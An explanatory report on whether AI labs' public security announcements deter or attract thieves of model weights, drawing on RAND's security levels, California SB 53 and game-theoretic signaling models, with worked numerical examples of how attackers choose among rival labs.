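# Whether publicizing strong security at AI labs deters attackers or attracts them

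## Model weights, attackers and security announcements

AI labs, the companies that train advanced AI models, store each finished model as a very large file of numbers called weights. Anyone who copies the file can run the model, so labs have good reason to guard it. A lab that strengthens its security must decide whether to announce it. The announcement may persuade some attackers that stealing the weights would not be worth it. It may also send them to a rival with weaker defenses, or lead them to suspect that the announcing lab has recently trained something worth stealing. The most likely response depends on how valuable the weights are to the attacker, who the attacker is, and exactly what the lab announces.

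### What a thief gets

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that help determine how the model turns an input into an output. A leading model has so many that the file containing them takes up terabytes. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the study by the American research organization RAND that introduced the scale of protection described below, argued for concentrating on this file. The weights are the product of the computing power, training data and improvements in method that make a frontier model (one that matches or beats the best of its day) hard to build. Reported training costs at the time were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A year later, *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) put the cost of the largest training runs at close to $1 billion.

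Someone who steals the weights avoids that cost. According to RAND, the thief then needs only the computing power to run the model and the model's architecture, which is the structure the weights fit into. RAND priced the computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words of text, and a thief may be able to work out the architecture from the weights. The stolen copy also runs outside the lab's control. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that a thief could remove the safeguards that make the model refuse harmful requests.

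Half a cent per thousand tokens is a misleading price for a thief who wants to use a stolen model widely, though. Newer models get better answers by computing for longer on each question, which shifts expense from training to use. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, considered a case in which training stays at the scale of GPT-4 while the computing spent on each question grows a hundredfold. A thief who wanted to run the model as widely as the leading labs do would then pay much more to run it than the theft had saved. But training has not stayed at that scale. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study, report that the computing power used to train frontier models has been growing about fivefold a year, so stealing a model now saves more. Running costs also matter little to someone who wants only a few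 copies for a narrow job, such as finding flaws in one government's software.

Know-how is harder to steal all at once than model weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues contrast a weight file, which gives its holder immediate use of one model, with the methods behind it, which would help a thief build more models. Some of those methods can be learned from the weights, but others are in code, documents and researchers' heads.

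A stolen model also loses value quickly. Ord estimated that the cost of training a GPT-4-level model falls about fourfold a year. At that rate, a competitor could match a $100 million model for $25 million after one year and about $6 million after two. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best downloadable models trail the best closed ones by about a year or less, so a thief who copies a model that has been on sale for some time gains a lead of months. Delaney and Acharya conclude that a state trying to catch up with the leaders would have to steal a lab's newest internal model before its release. Age matters less if the stolen model is good enough at AI research to help build its own successor, a prospect they stress. Outsiders may not know that an unreleased model exists, which is one reason a lab's announcements could matter to a thief.

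### RAND's five levels

RAND graded protection in five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strongest class of attack each level should stop. It defined the classes by an operation's people, time and money.

| Level | Attacks it should stop | Upper size of one operation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One person, several days, $1,000 | A hobbyist hacker |
| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic efforts | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | A professional hacker working alone |
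| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, $1 million | A well-known criminal hacking group |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber institutions | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million | A foreign intelligence agency's ordinary work |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 leading experts, several years, $1 billion | One of the few operations that a leading state cares about most |

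The sums in the table are for a single operation. RAND estimates that the top states can run SL4-level operations more than 100 times a year but reserve SL5-level ones for a handful of targets. A lab that reaches SL4 is therefore still within such a state's reach if the state makes the lab a high priority. The sums also leave out the tools and access that a state already has. RAND warns against pricing an attack as though the attacker had to build everything from scratch, and a lab that did so would overestimate how much its defenses deter a state.

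Insiders are hard to place on the scale because a disgruntled researcher has little money and perhaps no hacking skill, but is already inside the lab. RAND grouped insiders with crime syndicates because a robust defense against either takes a comparable investment. The SL2 measures are not aimed at insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a lab at that level.

The protection each level guarantees is open to dispute. RAND says a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" the matching attackers, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to" do so. The specialists RAND interviewed largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed deeply about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Two attackers could interpret the same stated level just as differently.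 A single gap, such as a second copy of the weights left on a less protected machine, can also defeat the other protections.

In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), developed with frontier labs and government partners, now sets out requirements for that level as additions to an existing US government catalogue of security controls. The existence of a standard does not show that any lab meets it, and outsiders mostly cannot tell which level the labs have reached. In the talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart said that the labs' actual levels are not public and gave a personal estimate instead.

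### What a lab can announce, and who hears it

A slogan, such as a website line about "industry-leading" protection, is the least informative thing a lab can publish, because it commits the lab to nothing that an outsider could check.

A stated security level is more definite. Delaney and Acharya report that Google described its Gemini 2.5 model as having "been aligned with RAND SL2". Anyone who knows the scale can tell from this which attackers the lab expects to stop and which it does not.

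A lab can go further and publish the design of its defenses. For example, it might explain that special hardware limits how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights, so that copying terabytes would take long enough for someone to notice. Independent engineers can use this information to judge whether the defense makes sense, but attackers can too. RAND's SL4 measures include marking details of the weight-protection system as sensitive, so a lab aiming for the upper levels will want to withhold much of the information that would make its claim convincing.

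An outside auditor can provide some evidence that a lab is secure without revealing how its defenses work. The auditor examines the systems, perhaps tries to break in, and publishes only a verdict. The verdict's reliability depends on how much access the lab allowed and how skilled the testers were. A test that imitates an attack by a criminal gang doesn't show what an intelligence agency could do.

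Labs also publicize how powerful or dangerous their protected models are, often alongside claims about security. This is partly because several labs have adopted policies that call for stronger protection once a model can do certain dangerous things. Under such a policy, a lab that announces stronger protection also reveals that it has built such a model or expects to build one soon. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of more capable models in 2025. They also report that several companies released models that year with extra safeguards because testing before release could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. This information would help an attacker identify a valuable target more than any slogan about security would.

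Labs usually write security announcements for customers, investors, regulators and staff rather than for attackers. Customers want to know that their data and service are safe, and investors want to know whether a competitor could steal the company's most expensive asset. Regulators ask about danger to the public. Staff learn what the lab expects of them and what it monitors. The lab may also be deliberately addressing potential thieves among its staff, since RAND's SL3 measures include making employees aware that the lab monitors their interactions with the weights.

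A lab can brief a large customer or a government office in private, but foreign intelligence agencies can read anything it puts on its website, and the law now requires some labs to publish security information there. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), places its fullest duties on companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models above a set amount of computing. Each must publish on its website its approach to a list of safety matters, including protecting unreleased weights from unauthorized transfer by insiders or outsiders. A company may redact passages to protect its cybersecurity, but it must describe and justify what it removed, as far as the security concern allows. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk.

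The act does exempt one kind of document from public-records requests, the summaries that labs send to the state's Office of Emergency Services about risks from internal use of their own models. But a lab must describe on its website how it protects its weights. In California, the largest labs can therefore no longer stay completely silent about their security, though they still control how much detail they give and what they emphasize. Practice varies more elsewhere and among smaller developers, and Bengio and colleagues note that some developers have made no public security commitments.

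### How attackers might respond

A house with a burglar alarm sign by the door is a convenient model for the possible responses.

An attacker is deterred when they decide not to try because the expected gain no longer justifies the expense, effort and risk. For example, a burglar might see a security sign and leave.

Displacement occurs when a deterred attacker switches to another target, place or method. A burglar deterred by an alarm might try the house next door, or phone the owner and pretend to be from the alarm company. Attackers switch targets only if they will accept a substitute. An opportunistic attacker will take any target that is good enough, but a committed attacker wants one particular lab's assets, as a burglar might want one particular painting.

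Value inference is an attacker's conclusion that heavily guarded assets must be very valuable. For example, a burglar who sees steel shutters and six cameras on an ordinary-looking house wonders what is inside.

The challenge effect refers to attacks meant to disprove a boast or win a reputation, whatever the asset is worth. For example, a "burglar-proof" sign may attract a teenager who wants nothing in the house. Target painting refers to both value inference and the challenge effect, in which an owner's statements about a target make it more attractive to attackers.

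One announcement can have several of these effects at once because different attackers read it. The same claim of strong security might lead a criminal group to give up on a lab and an intelligence agency to look at it more closely.

Frontier labs differ from houses in two ways. A burglar does not know what most houses contain, but everyone knows that a frontier lab holds weights that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce. If attackers infer value from a lab's security, they probably infer something narrower, such as that the lab has an unreleased model or that one model alarms its makers more than the others do. There are also far fewer frontier labs than houses, so a thief deterred by one lab has few other targets, all of them its competitors.

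No one has measured any of these effects at an AI lab. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND had earlier counted at least one leak of a leading model, arguably two, which is far too few to compare labs that publicized their security with labs that kept quiet. The lack of known thefts also doesn't show that publicity has deterred anyone. National-security specialists told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Such intruders usually stay hidden for years, so a lab with no reported theft may not have noticed one.

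This report therefore has to rely on evidence from elsewhere. Theorists have worked out how a calculating attacker should interpret a defender's claims, and where a deterred attacker would go instead. Experimenters have told people playing attackers about the defenses they faced and recorded how their behavior changed, which isolates the effect of the information but doesn't reproduce the stakes of a real theft. Criminologists have studied car thieves and burglars, who are real criminals but mostly opportunistic ones. Researchers have also compared what companies tell investors about security with the breaches that followed, but a company may write more about security because it already expects trouble. Cases of companies that boasted about their security and were then attacked can show that the challenge effect happens, but not how often. The labs' own announcements, and the attacks that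 followed them, are the most direct evidence, but there is the least of it. The experiments and crime studies hardly cover foreign intelligence agencies, which RAND's top two security levels are designed to counter.

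## What one lab's security claim tells an attacker, in theory

### The attack rule

A calculating thief attacks when p × V is greater than c, where p is the thief's estimate of the chance of success, V is what the thief believes the weights are worth, and c is the cost of trying, including the risk of punishment. *Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker–defender signaling game* (Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz, 2010) gives its attacker the same choice. Staying away yields nothing, and attacking yields the chance of success times the target's value, minus the cost of attacking.

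All three quantities are the thief's beliefs, so an announcement can shift them even if nothing has changed inside the lab. A claim of strong protection should lower p. A claim that the lab logs every access to the weights and works with the police should raise c. Value inference and the challenge effect both raise V.

Suppose that p is 0.2, V is 100 and c is 15. The attack brings in 20 on average and costs 15, so the average profit is 5. The lab then makes a claim that the thief believes, and p halves to 0.1. The weights must now be worth 150 for the thief to break even.

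| Believed value after the claim | Average gain (0.1 × V) | Payoff after the cost of 15 | Thief's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | −5 | Stays away |
| 140 | 14 | −1 | Stays away |
| 160 | 16 | 1 | Attacks, for less than before the claim |
| 200 | 20 | 5 | Attacks, for the same as before |
| 250 | 25 | 10 | Attacks, for more than before |

A claim can fail to deter without making the lab more attractive. At a believed value of 160, the thief still attacks, but the lab is a worse target than it was when it kept quiet. It becomes a better target only above 200, where the rise in V more than offsets the fall in p. A thief who was not going to attack in the first place would need an even larger proportional increase in V. Someone who valued the weights at 70 would have expected to gain 14 at a cost of 15, and so would not have attacked. After the claim, that person's estimate would have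 to more than double, to over 150, before an attack made sense. A paragraph on a website is unlikely to raise the estimate that much for someone who already knows roughly what a frontier model is worth, though news of an unreleased model might.

If an intelligence agency values the weights at 2,000, a cost of 15 deters it only when p is below 0.0075, and few security claims are convincing enough to lower p that far. The rule also treats an operation as a bet to be repeated until the results average out, and it's doubtful that an agency sees its top-priority operations that way.

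The rule allows a single attempt, but attackers usually get many. Ebel and Mitra (2022), in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, let the attacker choose how many attempts to make. Each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability s, and one success is enough to collect the gain G. With y attempts, the expected payoff is G × [1 − (1 − s)^y] − c × y. The attacker makes no attempts once s falls to 1 − e^(−c/G).

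Above that point, better protection can bring more attempts. If a break-in is worth ten times the cost of an attempt, the attacker does best with about 1.9 attempts against poor security, where each has a 75% chance of working, and about 3.7 against middling security, where each has a 24% chance. Below about 9.5%, no attempt is worthwhile. The lab still benefits from moving from poor to middling security, since the chance of an eventual breach falls from 93% to 63%. But if it convinced attackers that it had made this improvement, it might see more attacks afterwards and could wrongly conclude that the announcement had made it a more attractive target.

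Ebel and Mitra assume that attempts are independent and that each costs the same. These assumptions are implausible if the lab is watching for attacks. A lab that notices a failed attempt will close the route and start looking for the intruder, so later attempts become harder and riskier.

### When an attacker believes a claim

So far the thief has believed whatever the lab said. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) explains when such belief is reasonable, using the example of employers who cannot see how able their applicants are. A diploma can persuade these employers that an applicant is able, even if the schooling taught nothing useful for the job, as long as schooling is easier for able applicants. Less able applicants could earn the same diploma, but the higher wage would not be worth the extra effort.

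For a lab, the condition is that the benefit of being thought strong lies above the strong lab's cost of signaling and below the weak lab's:

strong lab's cost < benefit of being thought strong < weak lab's cost

If signaling costs both strong and weak labs more than it benefits them, no lab signals. If the benefit exceeds the cost for both, they all signal, and the signal doesn't help attackers tell them apart. Attackers also have to see the signal. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), written for the economics prize that Spence shared, describes such signals as costly and observable. Security spending that a lab keeps secret may stop a theft, but it can't deter anyone from attempting one.

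A slogan fails the test because it costs nothing to either kind of lab.

An audit can be a credible signal of strong security. Suppose a clean report costs a strong lab $1 million in fees and staff time, while a weak lab would first have to spend $20 million on repairs. If being thought strong is worth $5 million, only the strong lab buys the audit, and attackers are right to believe the report. If it is worth $30 million, the weak lab buys one too, but attackers are still right because it has made the repairs. The signal fails if the weak lab can get a clean report without the repairs, perhaps by keeping the auditor away from its worst systems. The report then costs either lab about $1 million, and attackers can learn no more from it than from a slogan.

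Prizes for finding flaws work in a similar way, except that the lab pays only if someone succeeds. A lab might offer $1 million to anyone who can copy a dummy weight file off its servers. A strong lab that puts the chance of this at 2% expects to pay $20,000, while a weak lab that puts it at 60% expects to pay $600,000. If being thought strong is worth $300,000 to each lab, only the strong lab makes the offer. But a thief who could get $100 million from the real weights will not reveal a working method for $1 million. An unclaimed prize is therefore decent evidence that hobbyists and freelance professionals can't break in, but very weak evidence that intelligence agencies can't.

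Spence's condition also requires the audience to know roughly how hard it would have been for a weak lab to send the signal. This assumption fits AI labs worst, since an outsider who reads a one-page audit summary can't tell whether the auditor would have passed almost any lab.

Economists call a claim that is free to make and impossible to check "cheap talk." *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that such talk can still carry information. In its model, a sender knows something that a receiver needs for a decision, but the two want somewhat different outcomes. In equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing only its own behavior, the sender reports only a range that contains the truth. Talk can be more informative when the two sides' preferences are closer, so a lab could tell a sympathetic regulator that it is "around SL3" and be believed.

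A lab's security claim is much less likely to persuade a thief. Strong labs would like thieves to know they are strong, and thieves would like to know which labs to avoid, but weak labs would make the same claim. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) explains that in the extreme case, where one side's gain is the other's loss, talk achieves no more than "babbling", meaning messages unrelated to the truth.

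*Deception by Design* (Pawlick and Zhu, 2015) models a defender who runs a network of real machines and honeypots, which are decoys meant to catch intruders, and who can describe each machine as either. The attacker wants to hit the real machines, and the defender wants the attacker to hit the decoys. Pawlick and Zhu found no equilibrium with honest descriptions. In the equilibria where the defender describes every machine the same way, the attacker ignores the description and decides based on the overall share of decoys. In their numerical example, the defender does much better with 41% decoys than with 40%, because at 41% the attacker gives up on the network.

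A thief who reasoned like this would ignore a lab's slogan and decide based on what is generally known about security at AI labs. But the attacker in Pawlick and Zhu's model knows the true share of decoys, while outsiders have little idea how well the labs are protected on average. A thief with no firm starting belief may give more weight to a lab's words than the theory predicts.

Threats of punishment are a special kind of security claim because they act on c. *Deterrence and Cheap Talk* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2019) models a defender whose ability to retaliate is either high or low, and who can announce either at no cost. The attacker hears the announcement and decides whether to attack. The defender then receives an unreliable signal of whether an attack occurred and decides whether to retaliate. The defender can't always be truthful in equilibrium, because if attackers believed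 every claim of high ability, every defender would make one. But in some equilibria the defender is truthful some of the time, and attackers strike less often than they would if the announcements carried no information.

Welburn and colleagues also found an effect they call "anti-deterrence". Under some conditions, the announcements make attacks more frequent but leave the defender better off, partly because the defender retaliates by mistake less often and partly because more of the attacks come when it is well prepared. The effect doesn't involve value inference, since the attacker learns nothing about what the target is worth. It also depends on the defender benefiting from successful retaliation. A private company has few lawful ways to retaliate against a foreign government, and interrupting a theft helps only if the lab does it before the file leaves its network.

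Many real claims fall between cheap talk and proof. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats the two as ends of a continuum, between which a speaker can lie but loses something by doing so. California's SB 53 moves the largest labs' published statements away from the cheap-talk end, because it forbids those labs to mislead materially about how they manage catastrophic risk. How far it moves them depends on how likely a lab thinks the state is to catch and penalize a false statement.

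### Why silence can look like weakness

If a lab could prove its security level, attackers might take its silence as a sign of weak security. Economists call this reasoning unraveling. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, arrived at it independently.

Suppose there are five labs, one at each of RAND's security levels from SL1 to SL5, and each can prove its level at no cost. If all five stay silent, an attacker can only assume the average, SL3. The labs at SL4 and SL5 are better than that, so they publish their proof. The attacker now knows that the silent labs are at SL3 or below, with an average of SL2, so the SL3 lab publishes too. That leaves two silent labs with an average of 1.5, so the SL2 lab publishes to avoid being underestimated. Only the SL1 lab is still silent,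 so the attacker can infer its level. Harbaugh and To (2005) describe the standard result that even the holder of bad news has to disclose it, or the audience will suspect something worse.

The argument holds only if everyone agrees that a higher level of security is better news for the lab. If strong protection also signals a valuable model, the best-protected lab may have the most to lose from proving its security.

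Suppose the attack rule still applies, with a cost of 15, and two kinds of lab are equally common. An ordinary lab has an older model worth 60 and protection that gives a thief a 0.2 chance of success, so the average gain is 12. The other kind has a new model worth 160 and protection that cuts the chance to 0.1, so the average gain is 16. A thief who can't tell them apart expects 14 and stays away. If the second lab proves how strong its protection is, and the thief knows that labs build such protection only for their best models, the thief expects 16 and attacks. The better-protected lab therefore keeps quiet. The ordinary lab has no reason to speak either, since nobody is attacking it. The thief can no longer take silence as a sign of weakness, because a silent lab is equally likely to have a valuable model and good defenses.

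Organizations sometimes keep good news to themselves. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) cites research in which top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings and mid-ranked schools the most likely. In another study it cites, the restaurants with the best hygiene ratings did not disclose them. Attackers differ from diners, and labs have different reasons for silence than schools do, but an attacker would still be unwise to assume that every lab that is quiet about its security is weak.

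Lecture notes on disclosure from Duke University (2025) list two more conditions for the argument. First, the sender always has the information and the audience knows it does. Second, disclosing the information has no downside for the sender. A lab with an undetected intruder fails the first condition because it doesn't know how secure it is. The second is even harder to meet, since the most convincing evidence of security would also help an attacker.

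### Protection that gives away what it protects

Where a defender spends money can reveal its weaknesses, even if it announces nothing. In Powell (2007), *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, the defender knows how vulnerable a site is and the attacker does not. The defender spends first, and the attacker sees the spending before picking a target. Extra money makes a weak site safer, but the attacker may also infer from it that the site is weak.

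A simple example shows how the second effect can outweigh the first. Suppose a lab keeps the same weights at two sites. Everyone knows that a thief has a 0.4 chance of stealing them from site B. At site A the chance is usually 0.3, but one time in five the site has a flaw that raises it to 0.6. A thief who can't tell whether site A has the flaw puts the chance there at 0.36 on average, and attacks site B. Now suppose the lab visibly spends extra on site A whenever it has the flaw, which lowers the chance from 0.6 to 0.5. The thief sees the spending, realizes that site A has the flaw, and attacks it, so the spending has raised the thief's chance of success from 0.4 to 0.5.

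Powell found that the defender should then allocate its money the same way whatever it privately knows. Game theorists call this pooling, and Zhuang and colleagues interpret it as a form of secrecy. Powell's result holds generally if an extra dollar does no more good at a vulnerable site than at a sound one. If a dollar does more good at the vulnerable site, fixing the weakness may be worth the risk of revealing it. In the example, if a repair brought site A down to 0.3, the thief would gain nothing from knowing about the weakness.

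This applies most directly to announcements that single something out. If a lab says it has just doubled the guard on one research cluster, attackers may wonder what was wrong there. AI labs are often hiding how valuable something is rather than how weak its security is, but the logic is similar. If a lab protects every model's weights to the same standard, attackers can't tell from its security when it has an especially valuable model, though the lab then has to protect ordinary models more than they need.

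In Powell's model, the attacker can see how the defender divides its money. That is plausible for concrete barriers around a public building but much less so for access controls inside a company. Outsiders learn about most of a lab's security spending only if the lab or someone who works there tells them. A lab can often fix a weak spot in private, and then it faces Powell's dilemma only when deciding what to publish.

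Disclosure is more useful to a defender who doesn't know which target the attacker prefers. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, 2005) models this situation with an attacker who can see how the defender has allocated its resources. Protecting one location makes attacks on the others more likely. The defender can use this to steer the attacker, sometimes by leaving a location unprotected, and it prefers the attacker to see the allocation. Steering only works if the attacker will accept another target.

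Nikoofal and Zhuang (2015) caution that a government that shows its defenses has to guess how terrorists value each target. If it guesses too low, it may overspend on high-value targets, and if it guesses too high, it may leave low-value targets undefended. If it keeps its defenses secret, it defends every target, which is safer when its guesses are poor. Labs may also guess poorly, since an attacker might want a small specialized model or last year's weights more than the lab expects.

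Zhuang and colleagues summarize earlier work by Bier and Zhuang, which found that a defender with no secrets should generally disclose its defenses, but that one with secrets can benefit from hiding or lying. Zhuang and colleagues extended this to repeated encounters. In their model, the defender is one of two types, which might differ in what the target is worth or in how well its defenses work. In each round, the defender chooses a defense and then tells the truth about it, says nothing or lies. The attacker updates its beliefs after hearing the message, and again after seeing whether an attack succeeded.

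Some defenders do best by saying nothing or lying, even though both take more resources than telling the truth. They do this to pass for defenders that interest attackers less, such as those with less valuable targets or better defenses. For a lab, this would mean talking about security in the same way before and after training an exceptional model. Secrecy or deception helps for at most one round if the attacker learns at the start of each round what the defender did in the previous one, but the benefit can last longer if past defenses stay hidden. These results come from numerical examples, so they show that secrecy can be the best choice but not how often it is.

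The trick depends on the attacker being unsure which type it faces, and the comparison with AI labs is weakest on this point. A frontier lab cannot pass for a company with nothing worth stealing. It may be able to hide an unreleased model, but only while its staff keep quiet and it doesn't have to explain a sudden tightening of security. Lying is less practical than silence because customers and regulators would hear the false statement too. A lab can still use decoys, such as fake weight files, without telling the public anything untrue. *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2017) counts decoys among six kinds of defensive deception.

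### One statement, several audiences

Thieves are only one audience for a lab's public claims. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) examines how the presence of one audience affects what another can believe.

In their game, a sender knows which of two situations is true, and each of two audiences picks one of two actions depending on what it believes. The sender can say anything without penalty, and nobody can check it. For each audience and situation, the sender gains or loses if the audience believes the truth instead of the lie. An audience that hears the sender in private can trust it only if the sender gains from the truth in both situations. In public, the sender's statement is credible if its gains and losses across the two audiences add up to zero or more in each situation. A sender that each audience can trust in private is therefore also credible in public,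 but the reverse does not hold.

Suppose a weak lab would lose 3 by admitting its weakness to thieves instead of bluffing, but gain 10 by admitting it to a regulator, because the regulator helps labs that own up and shuts down those it has wrongly relied on. Telling the truth in public would then gain the lab 7 overall, so thieves can believe a public statement that they would have dismissed in private. Farrell and Gibbons call this one-sided discipline. If the lab would instead lose 15 by being honest with thieves, telling the truth in public would leave it 5 worse off. In this case, known as subversion, the lab would bluff in public, and even the regulator could no longer trust what it read. The lab can solve this by briefing the regulator privately.

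Having customers may not make a lab more honest about its security. A weak lab wants both customers and thieves to think it is strong, so customers give it another reason to exaggerate. An audience makes a claim credible only if the lab would regret misleading that audience.

Claims about how powerful a model is work differently. A lab would like investors to think it has an extraordinary new model and thieves to think it doesn't, whether or not the model exists, so neither audience could believe what the lab said in private. Suppose that when the model exists, the lab gains 6 with investors and loses 3 with thieves by telling the truth instead of lying, and that when it doesn't, the lab loses 4 with investors and gains 5 with thieves. Telling both audiences the truth leaves the lab better off by 3 in the first case and 1 in the second, so a public statement is credible in both. Farrell and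 Gibbons call this mutual discipline. An announcement that a lab has built something remarkable may thus be more believable and more useful to a thief than a claim that the lab is well protected.

The lab may prefer to say nothing. If investors already assume that a remarkable model is coming and thieves do not, silence leaves both beliefs in place, while a public statement would change one of them. In the example, a lab that has the model gets 6 from silence and 3 from speaking, and a lab that doesn't gets 5 and 1. Farrell and Gibbons describe a similar case, in which a boss with two candidates for one promotion keeps both by not telling either of them their chances.

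For simplicity, they assume that neither audience cares what the other does. This is doubtful for an AI lab. Investors would care a great deal if a public statement led to a theft, since the stolen weights are part of what they paid for, and a thief may value the weights more after seeing investors pay for them.

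## Where deterred attackers go when labs are rivals, in theory

A thief who gives up on one AI lab can try another. If the labs' models are similar enough, a security announcement may move a theft to another lab rather than prevent it. Economists have studied the same problem with houses, cars and company networks, and have modeled when a well-protected target gains at its neighbors' expense.

### Why visible protection works twice

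Nizovtsev and Cremonini (2006), in *Understanding and Influencing Attackers' Decisions*, modeled attackers who can switch between targets. In one version the attackers know how secure each target is, and in the other they do not.

Suppose a thief makes ten attempts a year on two labs with equally valuable weights, and each attempt has a 4% chance of working. The thief can't tell the labs apart and makes five attempts on each, so each lab can expect 0.2 thefts a year. One lab then improves its security and halves the chance to 2%. If the thief doesn't know this, the lab still faces five attempts, and its expected thefts fall by 50%, to 0.1. If the thief does know and moves three of the five attempts to the other lab, the first lab's expected thefts fall by 80%, to 0.04.

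Nizovtsev and Cremonini distinguish between the direct effect of protection, which is a stronger barrier, and the behavioral effect, which is that attackers change targets. They warn that a defender who ignores the behavioral effect will spend too little on security or put the money in the wrong places.

The other lab now faces eight attempts, so its expected thefts rise from 0.2 to 0.32, which offsets part of this gain. Across both labs, expected thefts fall from 0.4 before the upgrade to 0.3 if the upgrade is secret, but only to 0.36 if the thief knows about it.

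Well-protected targets therefore have more reason to reveal their security, and poorly protected ones prefer to hide theirs, as Nizovtsev and Cremonini found. But by the unraveling argument, a weak lab can hide only while some stronger labs also stay silent.

It is less clear whether publicity helps defenders as a group. Nizovtsev and Cremonini (2007), in *Role of Signaling in Information Warfare*, concluded that the ability to signal leaves defenders better off overall and that security measures are more effective when attackers know about them. Cremonini and Nizovtsev (2009), in *Risks and Benefits of Signaling Information System Characteristics to Strategic Attackers*, claimed only that signaling may help under some conditions. Their finding that attackers prefer weaker targets concerns attackers who want money, and it holds only when other things are equal. That may well not be the case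 at AI labs, since a lab with more valuable weights has more reason to guard them.

### Three labs and one thief

Suppose a thief can afford one attack, at a cost of 5, on one of three labs. Lab A's weights are the most valuable and the best protected, and Lab C's are the least valuable and the worst protected. The thief knows what each lab's weights are worth but not how secure each lab is. The thief knows only that an attack succeeds 11.7% of the time on average.

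| Lab | Value of the weights | True chance of theft | Payoff expected from the average chance | Payoff at the true chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 5% | 6.7 | 0 |
| B | 90 | 10% | 5.5 | 4 |
| C | 80 | 20% | 4.3 | 11 |

A thief who knows only the average chance of success across the three labs picks Lab A because its weights are worth the most. The attack succeeds 5% of the time, and the thief breaks even. When each lab's chance is public, the thief picks Lab C and succeeds 20% of the time. Publishing the chances makes Lab A safer but makes a successful theft four times as likely overall.

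This result doesn't depend on the exact numbers. A thief who knows only the average chance of success always goes for the most valuable weights. If that thief learns the true chances and switches to less valuable weights, those weights must be easier to steal. Publishing the chances could make theft less likely only if the thief then gave up altogether. That can't happen here, because at least one lab is at least as easy to rob as the average, and all three are worth attacking at the average chance. If the most valuable weights also had the worst protection, the thief would attack the same lab whether or not the chances were published.

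A single owner of all three labs would keep these figures secret. The defender in *Choosing What to Protect* prefers to make its defenses public, but it controls the protection at every location, which works better for it than letting each location decide alone. Rival labs make their own decisions, and Lab A benefits from publishing its figure whatever then happens to Lab C.

### When publicity makes theft less likely overall

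The three-lab example assumes that the labs never improve their security, that the thief makes one attack and will accept any of the three models, and that the thief is right about the average. Publicity can help the labs as a group if any of these assumptions fails.

Lab C would probably improve its security once it became the easiest target. To become less attractive than Lab B, it must bring the thief's chance of success below 11.25%. The thief then attacks Lab B and succeeds 10% of the time, which is still twice the rate under secrecy. Lab B now has a reason to improve too, and the two labs may keep overtaking each other. This ends when the thief's chance of success is about 5.6% at Lab B and 6.25% at Lab C, because no attack is then profitable. Publicity has then stopped the theft, which secrecy would not have done, because Lab C had no reason to improve while the thief was attacking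 Lab A. But the labs have to pay for these improvements, and the thief can strike before they are finished.

A thief who wants only Lab A's weights has no reason to switch to another lab. Knowing only the average chance, this thief expects a payoff of 6.7 and attacks. Knowing the true chance, the thief expects a payoff of zero and has no reason to attack, and the other labs are no worse off. Knowing the true chance deters the thief only if Lab A's weights are worth no more than 100 to them. The intelligence agency in the earlier example, which valued the weights at 2,000, would attack anyway.

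A thief with the means to attack all three labs can attack every lab that looks profitable. If each lab's chance of being successfully attacked is secret, all three look profitable, so the thief attacks them all, and the chance that at least one attack succeeds is about 32%. If the chances are public, the thief drops Lab A, and the figure falls to 28%. In this case publicity removes an attack without adding one elsewhere, provided that a second or third stolen model is still worth having.

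Publicity also helps if the thief was too optimistic. Suppose the true chances were 2%, 3% and 4%, but the thief believed the average was 11.7%. The thief would attack Lab A, but would attack none of the labs after learning the true chances. Publicity can instead prompt an attack if the thief was too pessimistic. If the table's figures were correct but the thief believed the average was 4%, the thief would attack no lab until the labs published the figures, and would then attack Lab C. Thieves could plausibly make either mistake about AI labs, and nobody knows which is more common.

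In practice, one lab may disclose its security while the others stay silent. Suppose Lab A proves that a theft attempt against it has a 5% chance of success. A thief who knows the overall average can work out that the other two labs average 15%. Lab B now looks like the best target, with an expected payoff of 8.5 against 7 for Lab C, so the thief attacks it and succeeds 10% of the time. Lab A has diverted the thief to the next most valuable lab rather than the weakest one. Lab B can then protect itself by proving its own figure, which exposes Lab C. If Lab A offers only a slogan, the thief will ignore it and attack Lab A as before.

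Rivals also make value inference less dangerous for a lab that publicizes its security. If Lab A's proof makes the thief value its weights more, that value must rise from 100 to more than 270 before Lab A looks like a better target than Lab B again. For a thief who will consider no other lab, any rise above 100 is enough.

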